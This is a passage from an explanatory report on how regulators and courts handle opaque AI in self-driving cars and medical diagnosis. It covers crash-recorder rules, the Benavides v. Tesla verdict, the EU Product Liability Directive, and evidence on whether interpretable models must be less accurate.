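- **Images.** A correction of April 2026 made camera images mandatory from 7 seconds before the triggering event to 7 seconds after it.
- **Detected objects.** In February 2026 the European Commission, Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom proposed changes to the provisions on detected objects and on the precision of the data, as listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD* (2026).

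The 7-second figure is certain only for the April draft, because the June version amended the recording specifications again (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations*, 2026).

SAE International's *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), a recommended practice from an engineering association, advises recording only 5 seconds before a crash, on the grounds that no facts show a longer recording would change any crash analysis. In Tempe, the radar detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact. A 5-second recording would have missed that detection and the first change of classification. It would have captured the later changes, so investigators could probably still have found the main fault, but they would not have known how early the car could first have responded.

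The time after the event mattered more in San Francisco. SAE recommends recording up to 250 milliseconds of data from impact and rollover sensors after a crash. Cruise's robotaxi stopped within two seconds of hitting the woman, then dragged her about 20 feet, reaching 7.7 mph. If it sped up steadily, the dragging took about three and a half seconds, so a 7-second recording would have captured all of it, while a 250-millisecond recording would have ended before it began.

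A recorder that records in detail only after a collision or similar trigger may also miss dangerous behaviour that hurts nobody. For example, a robotaxi that passes a stopped school bus might leave no images in the required record, although Waymo keeps much fuller logs of its own.

Under draft guidance in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, investigators should be able to retrieve the data through an interface that follows a public standard, whether the data is stored in the car or on a remote server. They would then depend less on the manufacturer's tools. They could learn from the data when the system was driving and what was in front of it, but for an end-to-end network, even a complete list of detected objects would not establish why the car acted as it did.

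### End-to-end networks after the vote

In October 2026, Japan asked the UN working group to consider this problem. In its paper, Japan said that end-to-end systems respond flexibly to traffic and have less need for detailed maps, but warned that their decisions are hard to interpret and reproduce, and that investigators may be unable to find the root cause of an accident. It proposed that the group first identify the issues, then discuss whether such systems need their own requirements, and only then amend the rules.

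Any change is likely to take years. The second phase of the work begins with a meeting in The Hague on 7 December 2026, and the group has until January 2029 to deliver its proposals. Its terms of reference also call for performance-based, technology-neutral rules, which would be hard to reconcile with a requirement that applied only to end-to-end systems. Requiring every system to let investigators reproduce a decision would fit better, and replaying the recorded sensor data could satisfy that requirement without any explanation of the network's parameters.

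The Netherlands has suggested that authorities instead check how a company manages its AI, from collecting data to changing the model. Such a check could reveal that a company never tested its network on people with bicycles, but not what the network had learned from them.

### American, European and British rules

The United States has no federal safety rule specifically for automated driving systems. Carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet the general safety standards, and the safety regulator, NHTSA, can investigate and order recalls afterwards. Its Standing General Order of 2021 requires companies to report certain crashes, including some that involve driver assistance. Since June 2025, companies have had five days to report the most serious crashes. They can ask NHTSA to keep the software version and the crash description confidential, two details an outside investigator would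 most want.

The order depends on companies reporting honestly. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a penalty of $1.5 million over its incomplete reports on the San Francisco crash. Consumer Reports wants more detailed reports, including whether the car had left its intended conditions and whether a remote worker was involved. It also wants companies to report how many miles their systems drive, since nobody can calculate a crash rate from crashes alone. In 2026, however, NHTSA asked for approval to continue the reporting for three years with shorter reports and fewer requirements, saying that the changes sharpen the focus on information critical to safety.

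Adopting the UN template could add a safety case to the American system. According to NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment; Proposal for a New United Nations Global* (2026), each party to the 1998 agreement is expected to start putting a new global regulation into national law or explain in writing why it cannot. For now, NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance, possibly with a chapter on safety cases, and is taking comments until 31 July 2027. Consumer Reports warns that a safety case without independent review could become a paperwork exercise in which the manufacturer alone decides whether its car is safe enough.

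The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) already sets rules for approving fully automated vehicles. It requires vehicles to meet performance requirements and pass tests, and manufacturers to submit documents showing that the system poses no unreasonable risk. The recitals, on the EU's legal database EUR-Lex, give the complexity of the systems as the reason for requiring these documents. The EU therefore responded to complexity by asking for a better safety argument, not for an explanation of the system's decisions. The vehicles must also record events such as activation, emergency manoeuvres, failures and collisions. The EU AI Act adds little to these rules because it leaves vehicles largely to vehicle law.

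Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a self-driving vehicle to travel safely and legally without a person monitoring it. The government must write safety principles that aim for these vehicles to be at least as safe as a "careful and competent" human driver. A company is legally responsible for how each authorized vehicle drives, and it can be a crime to withhold safety information from the authorities or give them false information. The Act also creates inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them, without assigning blame, much as the NTSB does. Many details depend on later regulations, and the government has planned to have the full scheme running in the second half of 2027.

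| Rules | Record of events | Argument for safety | Account of the network's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation No. 185 and the global template | Yes, in a recorder | Yes, a safety case | No |
| NHTSA's crash-reporting order | Crash reports, but no required recorder | No | No |
| EU type-approval | Yes | Yes, with tests and documents | No |
| Britain's 2024 Act | Yes, with details in regulations | Yes, to obtain authorization | No |

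Whatever the last column shows, an authority that finds part of a safety case unconvincing may still ask for anything that would support it, including an explanation of how the network works. But a company that can meet the requirement through testing does not have to provide that explanation.

### *Benavides v. Tesla*

A 2025 trial in the United States showed how much a court can decide from crash data without an explanation of a network's reasoning. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with the driver-assistance system Autopilot on. He dropped his phone and bent down to find it. At roughly 60 mph, the car ran through a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light and hit a parked SUV. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and Dillon Angulo were standing beside the SUV. The crash killed Benavides Leon and seriously injured Angulo.

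Tesla blamed McGee, who had overridden the car's automatic speed control by pressing the accelerator. The injured man and the dead woman's family argued that Tesla let drivers use Autopilot on roads the system was not designed for, did too little to keep them attentive, and exaggerated what Autopilot could do.

Within minutes of the crash, the car sent Tesla a package of video and sensor data and deleted its own copy. Tesla said for years that it could not find the package. An expert for the plaintiffs then recovered data from the car's Autopilot computer, and Tesla located a copy on its servers. Tesla denied hiding it on purpose. According to the plaintiffs' expert, the data showed that Autopilot was steering, that the car never alerted McGee to take over immediately, and that its map marked the area as one where automatic steering should be restricted.

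This supported the argument about design. If the car had information that Autopilot was not meant for that road and kept steering anyway, a jury could judge that design choice without knowing how the network processed the SUV. The record of McGee pressing the accelerator helped Tesla in the same way. Only replay or simulation could have shown whether the car would have braked if he had lifted his foot.

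In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33% responsible and McGee 67%. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages against Tesla, bringing the amount Tesla owed to about $243 million. Tesla said after the trial that it would appeal. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict.

One jury's verdict does not bind other courts. The driver could share the blame in this case because Autopilot is a driver-assistance system, but after a robotaxi crash there may be no driver to blame. The UN recorder would not have helped here, because the UN rules do not cover driver-assistance systems. The data existed, but the plaintiffs had great difficulty getting it.

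In Britain, an injured person may not need the vehicle's data to obtain compensation. Under a 2018 law, if an insured automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer generally pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. Any dispute over the software is then between the insurer and the manufacturer, which can both afford experts.

### The EU's Product Liability Directive

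The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the 1985 directive that it replaces. The new directive expressly covers software, including diagnostic programs and the software in a car. People who suffer harm can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was careless, but they must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires.

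These things are hard to prove about a neural network when the manufacturer holds nearly all the evidence. A claimant who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can therefore ask the court to order disclosure. The court limits the order to what is necessary and proportionate and can protect trade secrets. It can also require the company to present the evidence in an easily understood form, if that would not cost too much.

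In several situations the court then presumes part of the claim, although the company can still try to disprove it:

| Situation | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company fails to disclose relevant evidence as ordered | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use | The product was defective |
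| The product was defective, and the harm is typical of that defect | The defect caused the harm |
| Proof is excessively difficult, for example because of technical complexity, but a defect or a causal link is likely | The defect, the causal link or both |

The last row matters most for opaque systems. The directive's recitals cite machine learning and innovative medical devices as sources of complexity, and also mention cases where a claimant would have to "explain the inner workings of an AI system". Claimants have to argue that they face such difficulties, but not prove it.

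Suppose a hospital buys a program in 2027 that clears chest X-rays without a doctor's review. The program gives an elderly woman a low pneumonia score, the hospital sends her home, and she dies of pneumonia. Her family sues the manufacturer, and the court orders it to disclose its test results. In these invented results, the program missed 30% of pneumonia cases on films from portable machines, like the one used for her X-ray, but only 8% on other films.

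The gap is evidence of a defect, and it also bears on causation. If the program had performed as well on portable films as on the others, it would have missed 8 cases in every 100 instead of 30. On that assumption, its weakness on portable films caused about 22 of every 30 misses, or 73%. Nobody can say whether her case was one of the 22, but a court could well find it likely and presume the causal link.

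The manufacturer could reply that patients X-rayed on portable machines are sicker and that their films are harder for anyone to read. It could show the film to ten radiologists and report that none of them saw pneumonia, or argue that earlier treatment would not have saved her. Each reply depends on tests or medical evidence, and the family can respond with its own. A saliency map would be a much weaker defence, but the directive does not require a company to prove that the map is faithful, so the family's expert would have to challenge it.

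The directive therefore moves some of the burden of opacity from the injured person to the manufacturer, but it gives no one a right to an explanation of the network. A company that understands its own system has a better chance of disproving a presumption, so it has a commercial reason to invest in explanation methods or interpretable models. National law still governs negligence claims against the doctor or the hospital.

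A manufacturer might also try to use opacity as a defence. In most EU countries, it can escape liability if no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, but not merely because it was unaware of the defect itself. The defence should fail in many cases where a network has learned a shortcut, because a test at another hospital can reveal the problem, as it did for Zech and colleagues in 2018.

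## Does an explainable model have to be less accurate?

A manufacturer that may have to defend its system in court has a reason to choose an interpretable model. The usual objection is that such a model makes more mistakes, which would harm patients or passengers.

Interpretable models are a subset of all models, so the best interpretable model for a task can at most equal the best model of any kind. The disputed claim, known as the accuracy–interpretability trade-off, is that the gap is large enough to matter on most real tasks. One inaccurate decision tree doesn't prove this, because a more accurate tree may exist. In practice, training on limited data also doesn't find the best possible model of either kind. Restricting a model to an interpretable form can then improve accuracy, because a very flexible model may learn accidental patterns in its training examples.

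### From Breiman to DARPA

Leo Breiman, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, gave the claim its best-known statement. Breiman (2001) wrote that in prediction, "accuracy and simplicity (interpretability) are in conflict". His main evidence was a comparison between single decision trees and random forests. A random forest consists of many trees, each grown with some randomness, which vote on the answer. Breiman gave single trees an A+ for interpretability and a B for prediction. Forests got an A+ for prediction and an F for interpretability, because nobody can follow the votes of 100 trees. The forest made fewer errors on all ten of his datasets, including these four:

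| Dataset | Error of a single tree | Error of a forest |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25.3% | 24.2% |
| Breast cancer | 5.9% | 2.9% |
| Letters of the alphabet | 12.4% | 3.4% |
| Handwritten digits | 17.1% | 6.2% |

Breiman advised researchers to aim for accuracy first and then try to understand the result, which is roughly what post-hoc methods do.

DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, made the trade-off a premise of its explainable AI programme, which began in 2017. *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, by Gunning and Aha, describes an apparent "inherent tension" between performance and explainability. It includes a graph on which deep learning is the most accurate and least explainable method, and decision trees are the least accurate and most explainable. The graph is "notional", meaning that it is based on a general impression rather than measurements.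 DARPA paid 11 teams to develop more explainable systems that still performed well, so it did not regard the tension as unavoidable.

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, is a persistent critic of the supposed trade-off. In lecture slides, Rudin (2021) calls DARPA's graph "phony baloney" and asks whether it assumes a static dataset and a fixed measure of success. Real projects often have neither. Rudin once worked with New York's power company to predict which manholes would catch fire or explode, using records that went back to the nineteenth century. In Quanta Magazine's *The Computer Scientist Peering Inside AI's Black Boxes* (2023), she recalls that the engineers objected when they saw that a model depended on the number of neutral cables, and their objection exposed a flaw in the database. In AIhub's *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity* (2026), she says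 the simple models eventually became more accurate than the opaque ones had been. This is a good argument for using an interpretable model during development. It is weaker evidence that the final model can be interpretable without losing accuracy, because someone could also have trained an opaque model on the corrected data.

### Hinton's surgeon

On 20 February 2020, Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, asked on Twitter about a hypothetical cancer patient who must choose between an opaque AI surgeon with a 90% cure rate and a human surgeon with an 80% cure rate. He asked readers whether they would want the AI surgeon to be illegal.

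The AI researcher Kate Crawford replied, "Let's talk about the 10%", and asked what would follow if the AI did consistently worse for women and Black patients. *Bias and the Myth of the Objective Average* develops this reply. Suppose the AI tends to fail on unusual tumours and the human on small ones. A hospital that knew this could send each patient to the surgeon more likely to succeed. If the two kinds of failure were independent and perfectly predictable, both surgeons would fail on only 0.1 × 0.2 = 2% of patients, and the hospital could cure the other 98%. A real hospital could not predict failures that well, but it could improve on 90%. It could learn much of what it needs from the outcomes of past operations, without understanding the network.

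Rudin objects that the choice leaves out a third surgeon, an interpretable AI that also cures 90%. She and the historian Joanna Radin had raised the same objection in 2019 to a similar choice between a human surgeon and an opaque robot. We Count's *Why Are We Using Black Box Models in AI* summarizes their essay, which is mainly about a 2018 competition. Entrants had to build a complicated opaque model of whether borrowers would repay and explain how it worked, but one team, which included Rudin, ignored the rules and submitted an interpretable model. Rudin's *What assumptions do we make when using black box predictive models?* reports that the interpretable model had an accuracy of 73.8% and an AUC of 0.806, compared with 73% and 0.80 for the best opaque models.

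A review by Rudin and colleagues, *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), calls the choice between interpretability and accuracy "in general, a false dichotomy". Rudin's earlier *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) makes this claim especially for structured data with meaningful features, such as a table of ages and blood pressures. A surgeon works from images and touch, so the loan competition is weak evidence about whether the third surgeon could exist. If the best interpretable surgeon cured 86%, the patient in Hinton's question would be choosing between two AIs, and would have to decide whether to accept a cure rate four percentage points lower in exchange for interpretability.

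### Asthma and pneumonia

The most famous case of people choosing the less accurate model is a mid-1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients would die. The aim was to let hospitals admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues report in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015) that neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset they had an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, an older method that adds up weighted findings. On another dataset they led by about 0.02.

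Other researchers on the project were training a less accurate model made of readable rules. According to the talk abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, it learned that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk, but they said the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment there worked so well that fewer of them died. If a hospital used the prediction to send such patients home, they would lose the care that had lowered their risk.

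The researchers were sure that the neural networks had also learned that asthma lowers risk, and they knew several ways to correct this, such as retraining without the asthma patients. They still rejected the networks, because the networks might have learned similar patterns that nobody had noticed. If pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, for example, a network might rate pregnancy as protective. The researchers went ahead with logistic regression instead. It had learned the same pattern about asthma, but anyone could see the asthma weight and change it.

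The researchers could have tested a network for the asthma pattern by switching the asthma input on and off, but a change in the output would not have shown whether the pattern was a mistake. The readable rule gave them something specific to ask the doctors about.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets with a generalized additive model, which gives each finding its own curve. Their version also includes some pairs of findings:

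g(E[y]) = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

Here E[y] is the probability of death, and g converts it to log odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of dying to the chance of surviving. β₀ is a baseline. Each fⱼ is a curve a doctor can look at, such as risk against age, and each fᵢⱼ is a heat map for two findings together. Logistic regression is the special case in which every curve is a straight line and there are no fᵢⱼ terms.

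To get a prediction, one reads a number off each curve and adds them all to a baseline of about −2.2, which corresponds to a 10% risk. Being 86 years old adds 0.35, and a temperature above 41.5°C adds about 1. If everything else is average, the total is −0.85, which converts to a risk of 1/(1 + e^0.85), or 30%. Suppose the patient also has asthma and the asthma term is −0.3 (an invented value). The total falls to −1.15 and the risk to 24%. A doctor who sees the negative term can set it to zero or make it positive.

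Caruana and colleagues trained the model on 9,847 patients and tested it on another 4,352. They also tried the method on a much larger task, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. The AUCs were:

| Model | Interpretable? | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Yes | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model, single findings | Yes | 0.854 | 0.780 |
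| Additive model with pairs | Yes | 0.858 | 0.783 |
| Random forest | No | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| LogitBoost (many small trees added together) | No | 0.849 | 0.784 |

On these tasks the additive model with pairs lost essentially no accuracy. But the comparison included no neural network. On the pneumonia data, the 1990s networks beat logistic regression by about 0.02, which would put them level with the additive model. The new study also left out the dataset on which the networks had led by 0.09, which would have been the hardest test for an interpretable model.

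The curves also revealed problems that the 1990s project had missed. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain appeared to lower the risk of death, perhaps because those patients also got earlier or more aggressive care. The heart-rate curve had an odd shape because the records contained no values between 40 and 120; someone had apparently coded every rate in that range as zero.

Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that the unrepaired model is correct for a health insurer, who wants to know how many patients will die under usual care. It needs repair only if a doctor will use it to choose treatment. The repair would probably lower the AUC slightly, because asthma patients in the test data also survived more often. The unrepaired model, which sends asthma patients home, would then rank higher by AUC.

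Additive models also have limits. The pneumonia model has 56 terms, which a determined doctor could review in an afternoon. The readmission model has more than 4,000, so Caruana and colleagues show only the six that contributed most to each patient's risk. Setting the asthma term to zero also does not show the true risk for untreated asthma patients, because the hospitals had almost no data on them.

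### Rashomon sets

Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, argues that success like the additive model's should be expected on many problems. The argument builds on Breiman's observation that very different models often fit the same data about equally well, which he named the Rashomon effect after a Japanese film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. With 30 variables, there are about 140,000 ways to pick five for a simple formula, and many of the resulting formulas may have errors within 1% of the best. Breiman also trained a small neural network 100 times from different random starting weights and got 32 distinct solutions with about the same error.

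The Rashomon set contains all the models that are nearly as good as the best one:

R = { f : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε }

L(f) is the error of model f, f* is the best model, and ε is the extra error we are willing to accept. If the best model is wrong 20% of the time and ε is one percentage point, the set contains every model that is wrong at most 21% of the time.

Suppose a complicated model puts the risk of death at 10% for patients aged 60, 12% at 61 and 11% at 62, while a simpler model says 11% for all three ages. Their estimates never differ by more than one percentage point, so a Rashomon set that includes every model this close to the complicated one also includes the simpler one. The general argument also depends on a large Rashomon set and on simple models that can come close to the complicated ones.

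Noise makes the set large. Patients with identical records can have different outcomes, and with 300 patients of each age, chance alone would typically shift an observed death rate of 11% by nearly two points, so the data can't show whether the bump at 61 is real. A complicated model that learns such bumps does worse on new patients, so the analyst tends to choose simpler models. A larger share of those perform about equally well.

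Rudin also thinks Breiman underrated simple models. Breiman's trees came from CART, a 1984 method that builds a tree one split at a time by rules of thumb, without searching for the best tree overall. Computers can now find accurate small trees within seconds or minutes, even for large datasets. Breiman also seems to have meant only such trees and linear formulas by "simple", whereas Rudin includes additive models.

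An important exception to the theory is problems with little noise, where the Rashomon effect may be much weaker. Object recognition has little noise because a photograph of a chair always shows a chair. Rudin acknowledges that very complex networks dominate vision and language. Breiman's table fits this fairly well. The forest's advantage was about one point for diabetes, where even the best model was wrong on a quarter of cases, and 9 to 11 points for letters and digits, which people can read almost perfectly.

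Medical images fall in between. A clear fracture is visible in the image, like the chair, but nobody can tell from a mammogram exactly who will have cancer in five years.

A large Rashomon set also means that two interpretable models can be equally accurate yet rate the same patient as high-risk for different reasons, one because of her age and the other because of her kidney function. Each explanation accurately describes its own model, but neither may be the reason she is ill. Rudin proposes examining the whole set to see which variables matter in every good model, which matter in some and which in none.

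### Tests on medical images

Rudin's group has tried to extend the argument to mammograms with networks that compare parts of a new image with parts of training images they have learned to treat as typical, and base their answers on the similarities. Rudin told Quanta Magazine that these networks had lost no accuracy compared with the benchmarks in computer vision, and that their real drawback is that they are much harder to train.

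Rudin's (2021) slides describe one of these systems, which classifies breast lesions in two stages. It first classifies the edge of a lump as spiky, blurred or sharply outlined, then uses that to predict whether the lump is malignant. Its accuracy matched that of an opaque network. But the dataset had only 1,136 images from 484 patients, and just 516 of those images showed the three kinds of edge used. If a network gets 80 out of 100 test images right, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 71% to 87%, so two networks that match on a test of this scale could still differ by several points. The design is also only partly readable, because the layers that measure how similar two lumps are remain as opaque as any others.

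A much larger test concerns breast-cancer risk. Mirai, an opaque network from MIT, predicts a woman's risk over the next five years from a mammogram. In *AsymMirai* (2024), Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues, including Rudin, kept Mirai's early layers but replaced the rest with a simple comparison. The new model finds where the left and right breasts differ most and bases the risk on the size of the difference. A radiologist can see this location. The researchers tested both models on mammograms from 81,824 patients.

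| | AsymMirai | Mirai |
|---|---|---|
| AUC for cancer within one year | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| AUC for cancer within five years | 0.66 | 0.71 |

The paper describes the performance as similar, but Mirai's lead was statistically significant at both horizons. Given one woman who develops cancer and one who does not, AsymMirai ranks them wrongly about five more times per 100 pairs than Mirai does. That gap matters in screening, but it is surprisingly small for a model that uses only one difference between the breasts. Rudin told AIhub that this asymmetry is a new imaging marker that can predict cancer years ahead, and radiologists could study it whichever model a hospital uses.

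On knee X-rays, the interpretable models did slightly better. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, trained networks to grade arthritis in two steps:

ĉ = g(x), ŷ = f(ĉ)

A network turns the image into ten findings that radiologists use, such as bone spurs and narrowing of the joint. A second part calculates the grade from those findings alone, so nothing else in the image should affect the grade. The typical error (root mean square) was 0.418 of a grade for the best versions and 0.441 for an ordinary network.

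Knees are a favourable case. Doctors define the grade largely by bone spurs and joint narrowing, so a network that must predict the grade from those findings loses little useful information. When Koh and colleagues used the same design to identify bird species, the best version was wrong on 19.9% of pictures and the ordinary network on 17.5%. The design would probably also lose accuracy on a disease with signs that radiologists have not yet named.

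Unlike a heat map, the design lets a doctor correct a finding, such as a bone spur the network has missed, and f then recalculates the grade. In simulated corrections, supplying the true values of two findings lowered the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. However, Mahinpei and colleagues showed in 2021 that the findings can carry hidden information. A network may output 0.63 for "bone spur" instead of 0.60 because of something unrelated, and f can learn to use the difference. The grade still comes from the ten numbers, but those numbers then contain information about more than the findings they are named after.

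### Sparse language models

The main drawback of making language models explainable has so far been the extra computing power required. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small language models in which nearly every weight was zero. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which leaves less room for the superposition that makes ordinary neurons hard to interpret. One model had to close quoted text in computer code with the right kind of quotation mark. The researchers found that one neuron detected quotation marks, another distinguished single from double ones, and an attention layer then copied the type to the end of the text.

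On a set of simple tasks like this one, the parts of the network needed for a task were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with the same overall prediction error. But the sparse models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of similar ability, so a company with a fixed budget would get a much weaker model. The researchers also found that larger sparse models could be both more capable and easier to read, so the trade-off is not fixed. Nobody has yet built an interpretable model that competes with the leading language models. Rudin, who doubts the trade-off almost everywhere else, told AIhub in August 2026 that researchers don't know what interpretability would mean for language models.

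### Modular and end-to-end driving

A like-for-like test in driving would run a modular system and an end-to-end system on the same routes, with the same sensors, training data and computing power. Published comparisons usually hold only some of these constant.

Dauner and colleagues (2023), in *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning*, compared planners that all received the same list of surrounding vehicles and pedestrians. A mostly rule-based planner, which simulates several speeds and positions along the lane and picks the best, drove better in simulation than the learned planners and won that year's benchmark competition. The learned planners were better at predicting the path a human had taken, but their accuracy at this was a poor guide to how well they drove. In 2024, a learned planner called PLUTO overtook the rule-based one. Neither result tests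 the main argument for end-to-end designs, that the list leaves out useful details.

Results from two driving systems suggest that readable outputs need not make driving worse. UniAD planned better paths when it also had to predict where other road users would go, though the tests used recordings, in which other drivers cannot react to the car. Alpamayo-R1 planned better in difficult cases when it also wrote a rationale. In both systems, however, the readable output may not account for what the car does.

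### The accuracy of a doctor and a model together

All of these comparisons score the model alone, but in a hospital a doctor usually makes the final decision. If the doctor can spot an interpretable model's mistakes more easily, the less accurate model may lead to the more accurate diagnosis. *Why Interpretability in Machine Learning?* (2018) derives such a result mathematically, but it lets the opaque model give the person only a yes or a no, while the interpretable model can give more information. This unfairly favors the interpretable model, because an opaque network can also report a probability.

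A simpler calculation shows what the argument depends on. Let a be the model's accuracy, r the share of its errors that the doctor corrects, and w the share of its right answers that the doctor spoils by overruling them. The accuracy of the two together is

a + (1 − a)r − aw

Suppose an opaque model is right 92% of the time, and a doctor corrects a fifth of its errors but changes 2% of its right answers to wrong ones. The share of correct diagnoses is then 0.92 + 0.016 − 0.0184 = 0.918. An interpretable model is right only 90% of the time, but the doctor can follow its reasoning and corrects half of its errors. If the doctor again spoils 2% of the right answers, the share is 0.90 + 0.05 − 0.018 = 0.932, or about 14 more correct diagnoses per 1,000 patients. These figures are invented, and the table shows how easily the models' ranking can change.

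| Model | a | r | w | Together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opaque | 0.92 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.918 |
| Interpretable | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.932 |
| Interpretable, doctor corrects fewer errors | 0.90 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.912 |
| Interpretable, doctor spoils more right answers | 0.90 | 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.914 |
| More accurate opaque model | 0.95 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.941 |

With w at 0.02, the interpretable model beats the opaque model in the first row only if r exceeds about 0.36, and the one in the last row only if r exceeds about 0.59. In the first row, the doctor makes the result slightly worse, lowering it from 0.92 for the model alone to 0.918.

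Doctors probably do not reach such values of r, since explanations have rarely helped clinicians notice wrong advice in experiments. But most of those experiments used post-hoc explanations, and doctors might do better with an additive model or a list of findings they can correct. Only a trial that measures r and w for both kinds of model on the same patients could answer the question.

In a car with no human driver, however, nobody can correct an error or spoil a right decision, so r and w are both zero and the joint accuracy is a. The opaque system at 0.92 then beats the interpretable one at 0.90. A remote worker can do little to change this, because a crash usually develops within seconds.

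Engineers can still use their understanding of a system to improve it between software versions. Suppose the opaque system fails in 80 of 1,000 test situations and the interpretable one fails in 100. If engineers can find and fix 10% of the opaque system's failures with each update but 30% of the interpretable system's, one update would leave the opaque system with 72 failures and the interpretable one with 70. The interpretable system would then fail less often, provided the company made the fixes in simulation rather than waiting for the failures to happen on the road.
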